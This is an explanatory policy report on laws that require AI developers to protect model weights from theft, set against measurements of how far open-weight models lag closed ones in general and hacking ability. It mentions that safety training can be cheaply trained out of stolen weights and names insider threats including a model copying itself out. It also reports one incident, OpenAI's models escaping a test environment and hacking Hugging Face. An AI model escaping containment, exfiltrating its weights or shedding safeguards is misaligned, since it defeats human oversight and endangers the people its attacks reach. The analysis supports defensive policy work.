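# Whether domestic weight-security mandates matter when rival developers release open weights

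## What weight-security rules require and why open weights put them in doubt

A weight-security mandate legally requires a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to protect its model weights from theft. Model weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that touches on weight protection, the European Union has a code of practice that goes further, and a member of the US Congress has drafted a federal bill. Critics of such rules point to developers, many of them Chinese, who publish their weights for anyone to download. If these models are only months behind the protected ones, preventing theft of the protected ones may achieve little.

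### Why holding the file is enough

A language model converts the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. The weights hold nearly everything the model learned in training, which for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes a large data centre and often months. Running the finished model takes a server or a rack of suitable chips, plus a program that performs the multiplications in the right order, which is free for common designs. An unusual design would give a thief some extra work, but someone who can copy the weights can probably also copy the code that loads them.

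Anyone who holds the file also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts, but it can't do this when someone else runs the file. The file does include the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but that habit is stored in the weights, so the holder can train it away. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-weight model from Meta for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities intact. Retraining a far larger frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with building it.

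The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, or offers none at all. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights, and anyone can download, run, alter and share them. Nobody can recall them afterwards. Stealing a closed model's weights therefore gives a thief roughly the same control that anyone gets by downloading an open model, which is why weight security and open release need to be considered together.

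### RAND's five security levels

Weight security is usually measured against the five levels, SL1 to SL5, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, an American research institute. The report sorts attackers by their resources and skill, and sets each level by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it and adds more. The right-hand column gives one example control per level, which would not be enough on its own to reach that level.

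| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords and access lists on the storage that holds the file |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Multi-factor login and prompt software updates |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central, monitored stores that very few staff can reach |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory during use |
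| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks with a physical cap on outgoing data |

The cap on outgoing data can protect weights even after an intruder is inside. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file. Copying it out takes about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second but about 116 days at a hundred kilobytes a second, which gives the defenders more time to notice. The delay alone can also make the theft less useful, because someone may publish an equal model for free before the copying finishes.

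It is hard to establish where the leading labs stand on this scale because most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it described more than a hundred security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, a target that corresponds roughly to SL3. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that security against the most capable states would take years of further investment. Public evidence does not establish that any leading lab has reached SL4, and a company's description of its target is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The leading labs are probably around SL3 at best, and it is uncertain whether all of them reach it.

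### What the law demands as of December 2026

A weight-security law can impose a duty to disclose, under which the developer describes its protections, or a duty to protect, under which it must reach a stated level of security, for instance by stopping a named class of attacker. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights. Those frameworks do cover security, but the American statutes mostly require developers only to describe their measures.

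The earliest of the three state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its clause on weights binds only a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A heavily funded start-up with few sales is therefore exempt from the clause, whatever it has trained. Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten matters, the seventh of which is their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify which attackers these practices must stop or set a minimum level of security. Companies may redact anything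 that would endanger their cybersecurity if they explain the redaction in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

Still, the clause has some force, because the company must do what it has written. Kodama and Chen of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, write in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little in the binding document. Anthropic keeps two documents, according to its *Voluntary Commitments* page. Its compliance framework for SB 53 covers how the company protects its weights, while a separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds the law.

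California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Such a theft counts as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law would not require a report merely because a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model and used it quietly. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The law did not cover that episode either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California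 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, closely follows California's law. It has the same thresholds and almost the same sentence about unreleased weights, but requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail". It shortens the reporting window to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and keeps the condition of death or injury. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, so the act is not yet in force in December 2026.

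Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights, and each year they must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the framework requirements. This is a real improvement on self-description, but the audit checks whether a company does what it said it would, so a company could pass with modest defences that it had described honestly.

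AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another Washington think tank, accordingly describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a serious case for this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policy, and that governments do better to let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence and then verify it. The argument seems stronger for judging a model's dangers, where the science is young, than for protecting its weights, because computer security is an established field and other industries already operate under enforced standards. RAND has studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors for lessons that AI developers and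 the US government could use. Defences against top state attackers are less mature, so the case for waiting is stronger there.

### Where a duty to protect begins

The European Union comes closest to stating a level of protection. Its AI Act applies to developers that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Kodama and Chen, each signatory to the code must define a "security goal" that names the attackers it will protect its models against. These must include insiders, such as a model that tries to copy itself out, and outsiders who do not work for a state. The signatory must then adopt measures adequate to meet the goal.

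This minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, although the two schemes do not correspond exactly. It does not cover state attackers, but signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of the model's current and expected capabilities. Whether that includes states depends largely on the signatory's judgement and on what the AI Office will accept. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the act's requirements. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

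Representative Obernolte's draft *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) starts from the state model and adds ways to strengthen it. A large developer would publish a framework describing how it secures "nonpublic model weights", and an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for each topic the frameworks must cover, including weight security. Depending on how the regulations were written, they could set a real standard of protection or only add to the list of things developers must describe.

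The draft would also have a licensed verifier judge whether practices are adequate at "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also drops the injury condition, so unauthorized access to the weights would have to be reported within 72 hours whether or not anyone was harmed. This may be the bill's most useful change for weight security, because a government cannot respond to a theft it doesn't know about.

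Anthropic (2026) proposed a direct duty in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Covered developers would have to maintain a security program for the whole development environment, "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe it publicly in general terms, give the regulator details on request and run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company's systems. They would also have to report theft of weights within 15 days, again whether or not it caused injury. The company argued in its accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in protecting them, which is a reason to examine its reasoning carefully but not to dismiss it.

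The phrase "scaled to the consequences of compromise" avoids fixing a level of security that would soon be out of date. But if an equally capable model's weights are already freely available, a developer could argue that it has less duty to protect its own, because their theft would have smaller consequences.

The table shows coverage and reporting for all six. "Large" marks the threshold for the weight-security duty where the text has more than one tier.

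| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Developers covered | Duty on weights | Report of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations; large: over $500m yearly revenue | Publish and follow own practices | 15 days, only after death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Effective 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, described "in detail" | 72 hours, only after death or injury |
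| Illinois SB 315 | Effective 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, plus yearly audit | 72 hours, only after death or injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Signatories with models at or above 10^25 operations | Stop at least non-state outsiders and insiders | 5 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft | Over 10^26 operations; large: over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow own practices, under federal minimum requirements, plus yearly audit | 72 hours |
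| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500m yearly AI revenue or over $1bn yearly AI research spending | Maintain a program scaled to the consequences | 15 days |

California may yet move towards a duty to protect. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November release from the Governor of California, recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, with independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations would need legislation. California law currently sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a survey on the forum LessWrong.

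### Why guard a file if a near-equal one is free?

Suppose a law requires an American company to spend heavily on protecting the weights of its best model. Some months later, a foreign developer outside the law's reach releases the weights of a model about as good. A criminal or foreign agency that failed to steal the American weights downloads the free ones, trains away the model's refusals and uses it as planned. The law has delayed the misuse by a few months, and its cost has fallen on the company that was careful. The same reasoning applies, slightly less strongly, to a law that only requires the company to describe its security measures.

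American lawmakers have mostly not addressed the doubt that open weights raise about weight-security rules. In defining "catastrophic risk", California and New York exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Dangerous information therefore still counts against a developer if the only other public source is an open-weight model, but not if anyone could find it in a library. The federal draft keeps that exclusion, but its weapons clause also refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", and a company might argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. The EU's Code explicitly exempts a closed model from its security commitment if some openly downloadable model is more capable.

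How much the objection proves depends on a handful of quantities. The capability gap, *G*, is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the first open-weight model reaching it. A thief rarely gains all of *G*, because the theft may come late. If the closed model reached that level *a* months before the theft, the thief gets the remaining lead:

*L* = *G* − *a*

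If open models trail closed ones by nine months, stealing a closed model's weights in the second month gives the thief a seven-month advantage, and stealing them in the eighth month gives only one. Stealing them before release, while only the company's own staff are using the model, can give nearly the full nine months. The gap may also differ by ability, with open models close to closed ones at writing code but well behind at something more dangerous.

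A rough estimate of what a mandate is worth then looks like this:

*value* = Δ*p* × *L* × *h* − *C*

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of a theft, *h* is the extra harm a thief can do for each month they have the model before everyone else, and *C* is the cost of the rule, including any business or research it drives abroad. The formula is crude because harm is unlikely to run at a steady monthly rate, and a thief who builds on a stolen model may keep some benefit after an equally capable one is freely available. Capabilities also spread without anyone stealing the weights, which lowers the value of guarding them.

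Even so, it shows where the disagreement lies. Critics who cite open weights are arguing that *L* is small. If *L* were zero, no security standard could justify its cost on these grounds, but even a short lead can outweigh a considerable *C* if *h* is large enough. The limited reach of current American laws is a separate problem that concerns Δ*p*. Labs already guard their weights for commercial reasons, so a rule should get credit only for the protection it adds. A rule that makes a company describe what it already does may add very little.

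## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Analysts measure the capability gap, *G*, as a length of time, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they can score every model. They pick a score, find the dates on which the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached it, and count the months between them. Figures for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Much of the spread comes from how analysts define catching up and which tests they use.

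### From scores to months

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass certain scores on several benchmarks. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the first open model to pass several of the same scores. Each of these shared scores gives a gap of about 4.3 months. An analyst can repeat this comparison at every five percentage points on many benchmarks and average the resulting gaps.

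One open release can produce several gaps, depending on which closed model it is compared with. Suppose closed models reach a score of 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, while open models stay below 50 until September, when one scores 70. That model is two months behind the best closed model it matches. But open models reached 50 eight months after closed models did, and 60 five months after, so the average gap over the three scores is five months. Someone who stole the January model straight away would have held it for eight months before a free equivalent appeared. Averaging the gap over many scores therefore gives a figure closer to *G* than measuring it only from the best closed model an open release matches.

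The lag should be measured to the day an open model's weights appear, which can be later than its launch. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For closed models, analysts use the public release date because outsiders can't observe anything earlier, though the developer may have had the model for months by then. The measurements below compare only released models, so they probably understate how far ahead the best closed models are.

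### Looking back and looking forward

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the most recent measurement, using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This backward-looking gap measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open one.

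Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models that day with 368, which no open model had reached. The forward-looking gap is the time between its release and that of the first open model to match it. Policymakers need this gap because a thief would presumably want the best model available, and that model's remaining lead depends on when a free equivalent arrives. Nobody can measure the gap until then. The backward-looking gap is a reasonable forecast if the gap is steady, but it is too short if open models are falling behind and too long if they are catching up.

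The backward-looking gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Launch-day figures therefore show the gap at its smallest.

Raschka's numbers allow a rough check on *G*. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already above that level on 4 November, so open models took at most 148 days, or about five months, to reach it. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, matched the score on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5. On this index, the developer that currently determines *G* is therefore Chinese and outside the reach of American law.

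### Tests of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded to three in its headline), with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 was released, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

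For its May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This rule is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up even when it probably still trails slightly. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

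The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's scale. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5. The longer figure is the relevant one for someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day.

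The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also arrived at eight months, by a different method. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April using an approach from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

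*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty together from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

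DeepSeek's own evaluations put V4 Pro level with closed models that were only two months old. Their results seem to differ from CAISI's mainly because the two used different tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on a public mathematics test. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the non-public part of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

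Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. But it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro, from two months earlier.

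A larger 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings found the same pattern. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference from mid-2024 onwards. There is less evidence for abilities far from mathematics and programming, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

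### Tests of hacking ability

Cyberattacks are one of the clearest ways a stolen model could do harm, so the gap in hacking ability may matter more for a weight-security mandate than the gap in general ability. The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that used two kinds of test.

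The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, while the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and this held at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind.

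AISI also ran the models on simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than those from narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks. A stall might also reflect poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

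CAISI's separate tests agree with the shorter figure, finding that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, then four months old. Other estimates are slightly longer. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts the stronger GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch built the index earlier that year from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, or code that turns a software flaw into a working attack.

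The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They did not estimate its lag in months, but their results show that an open model can be closer to the frontier on some parts of an attack than on others. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 made partial progress on many flaws and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

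On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, although a real network would have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary.

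### Why the measurements disagree

The table leaves out Kimi K3's cyber results, which do not come with a figure in months.

| Open model or period | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3.5 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Same index, lenient rule for catching up | 4 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Same index, strict rule | 6 months on average |
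| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, public and private tests | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability, public and private tests | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

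The difference between public and private tests is probably the most important. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on a known test improves. Both raise the score more than they raise real ability. Epoch thinks open developers may do more of this adjusting, which is partly why it thinks its four-month figure is too short.

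There are other possible explanations for the longer lag on private tests. People who run these tests often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score unnoticed. This can't easily explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce scores the developers had published. Some leaks also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and some private reasoning tasks have passed through closed developers' services during testing. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the 4 to 6 months measured on public tests, but may be somewhat shorter than the 8 to 10 months measured on private ones.

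Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set becomes misleading over time. Once most models score above 90%, a test can no longer separate them. GLM-5.2 scored nearly the same as the best closed models on the mathematics tests that CAISI used, but this is weak evidence of how they would compare on harder problems.

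AISI's two kinds of test suggest that longer tasks tend to produce larger gaps. A model that is slightly less reliable at each step fails much more often over a whole sequence. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, their chances of finishing 32 steps without an error are about 72% and 19%. This exaggerates the effect, because real attacks allow retries, but a short test can still miss a difference that matters in practice.

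Results also depend on how hard evaluators try to get the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt from its developer. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. AISI did not specially tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined attacker can spend months improving an open model's tools and retraining it, so tests run shortly after release may overstate the gap for that attacker.

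Most of these comparisons also give models similar numbers of tokens rather than similar amounts of money. At advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with tasks that DeepSeek sometimes solves, but not with tasks it can't solve.

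### Is the gap growing?

The rise in Epoch's estimates from three months in 2025 to four in 2026 is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the earlier average had a wide margin of error and Epoch changed its method in between. The 17-benchmark comparison does suggest that the gap is growing. In both its public and its private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has widened since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the trend is less likely to be an accident of one test.

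The gap in hacking ability, however, seems to have narrowed. AISI found that open models from January to September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models. Raschka's launch-day figures show no steady growth either: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after all the cyber tests described above, so their results may already be out of date.

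Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on an Artificial Analysis index. The line reached zero on the date that gave Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) its title. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But a single strong closed release could change the closed rate, and closed developers have strong incentives to produce one.

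Nathan Lambert makes the most developed argument that the gap will grow. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, predicts that American closed labs will clearly draw ahead. Lambert gives two main reasons. First, training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, and he expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Second, closed labs have many more customers using their models for real work, and can learn from where those models fail. He thinks this will matter more as training relies more on practice at realistic tasks. He doubts that changes in distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, will decide the outcome.

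Lambert concedes that the evidence so far has surprised him. Because the closed labs have so much more computing power, he expected their lead to have grown already, especially from the second half of 2025. He argues that benchmarks miss some of what closed models do better, such as handling unfamiliar requests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he objects to describing the gap as a single number because it hides which abilities are being compared.

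The results on private and long tasks give this argument some support. It would be stronger if Lambert could name a test on which the lead should grow, since an advantage that no benchmark measures is hard to check. His prediction about funding is easier to test. But by his timetable, any effect on the models would mostly appear in 2027, so the close result for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not refute it.

His argument also applies less to hacking. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* suggests that open models may stay fairly close to the frontier in narrow areas of programming, because developers can train for them on public code. If hacking ability comes mostly from being very good at programming, open models could fall further behind overall while staying close in hacking. There are signs that open models are improving quickly at hacking. In July, Kimi K3 could not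 complete any exploit that ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench. By October, Epoch had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions without those fixes, for about $1,000 each. The tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that open models can now complete some attacks.

Sudden jumps by closed models make it especially hard to predict how long open models will take to catch up. Epoch found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models followed the old trend six to seven months behind, they would take 13 or 14 months to match it. That estimate is probably too long, because open models passed Claude Fable 5's general score within five months of its release. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the jumps that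 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

The difference in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays constant. The length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.4 times as long. Someone who stole closed weights would then gain more from each month of lead.

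As of December 2026, released open-weight models seem to trail released closed ones by about five to eight months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking, on the best reading of the evidence. The range for general ability gives more weight to private tests than to launch-day comparisons. Either gap could be larger for a model that has just made an unusual jump.

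## What a stolen model adds when a similar one is free

The measured gaps all start from a closed model's public release, but a thief can steal the model earlier, while only the company's staff have it. Estimates of the remaining lead therefore have to include the months before release.

### Working out the remaining lead

The capability gap *G* has two parts: the months *b* for which the developer holds a finished model back, and the months *g* between its release and that of the first equally capable open-weight model. With *a* as the model's age at the time of the theft, counted from completion, the remaining lead becomes:

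*L* = *b* + *g* − *a*, or zero if that is negative

The table below takes *g* as four months, Epoch AI's lenient average for early 2026. The other inputs are invented: the developer holds the model back for three months, the rule lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points beyond what the developer would have achieved without it, and a thief does $1 billion of extra harm for each month of lead. The last column multiplies the five points by the $1 billion and by *L*, and leaves out the cost of the rule.

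| Date of theft | Age *a* (months) | Lead *L* (months) | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On completion | 0 | 7 | $350m |
| On release | 3 | 4 | $200m |
| Two months after release | 5 | 2 | $100m |
| Five months after release | 8 | 0 | $0 |

Only the ratios between the dollar amounts are meaningful. Preventing a theft on the day a model is completed is worth three and a half times as much as preventing a theft two months after release.

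If a theft is equally likely at any time in the year after a model is completed, the stolen model's average lead over open models is 7² / (2 × 12), or about two months. The lead starts at seven months and shrinks to zero, so a thief who strikes in the last five months of the year gains nothing. If open developers caught up twice as fast, the lead on completion would be 3.5 months and the average would fall to about half a month. On these assumptions, halving the initial lead removes three quarters of the average benefit. An attacker who can choose when to strike would strike early, however, and so would gain more than the average.

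The formula also gives the value of security that only slows a thief down. If a cap on outgoing data made copying the model take 116 days, a thief who started the day the model was completed would finish with a lead of just over three months instead of seven.

Delaying a model's release does not by itself give a thief more time. If open developers keep to their own schedule, each extra month of delay adds one to *b* and subtracts one from *g*, leaving their sum unchanged. The delay does make the lead look shorter to anyone who compares release dates.

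The formula can be applied to Anthropic's Mythos Preview using real dates. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, describes both models as strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would therefore have had nearly five months before something similar was free. An earlier theft would have given the thief longer, since Anthropic was already using the model to find software flaws before the announcement.

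The two models may not be quite equal. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to a Spanish-language article on the dispute over GLM-5.3's risks (Blanco, 2026). Epoch's cyber index suggests a larger gap, so the thief may have kept some advantage after August.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Harm may jump when models gain a new ability, rather than accrue at the steady monthly rate the formula assumes. For example, an attacker whose model can find a flaw but can't exploit it still needs an expert, until a model can do both. If the stolen model has crossed such a threshold and the free ones haven't, the theft is dangerous even when their benchmark scores are close. If they have all crossed it, a somewhat better stolen model may add very little.

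In that case, the thief's useful lead ends when a free model crosses the threshold, which can happen before any free model matches the stolen one. Suppose that, in the example above, open models become good enough for a certain kind of attack three months after the closed model is completed. The thief then has a three-month lead for that attack, even though the stolen model remains better overall until the seventh month.

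The formula probably overstates the value of very short leads when attackers are slow. An attacker may need several weeks to obtain chips, set up tools and choose targets, so a one-month lead could be worth almost nothing. The formula probably also understates the lasting damage from fast attackers, because one who breaks into a network in the last week of the lead can stay there long after it ends.

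The error is largest if the thief publishes the weights. The stolen model then becomes the free equivalent, and everyone gets it *L* months early. The monthly harm *h* must then include the harm from every attacker who downloads the file, not just the thief. Publication also eliminates the remaining lead of every other closed model that is no more capable, so a breach at one company destroys part of what its competitors were paying to protect.

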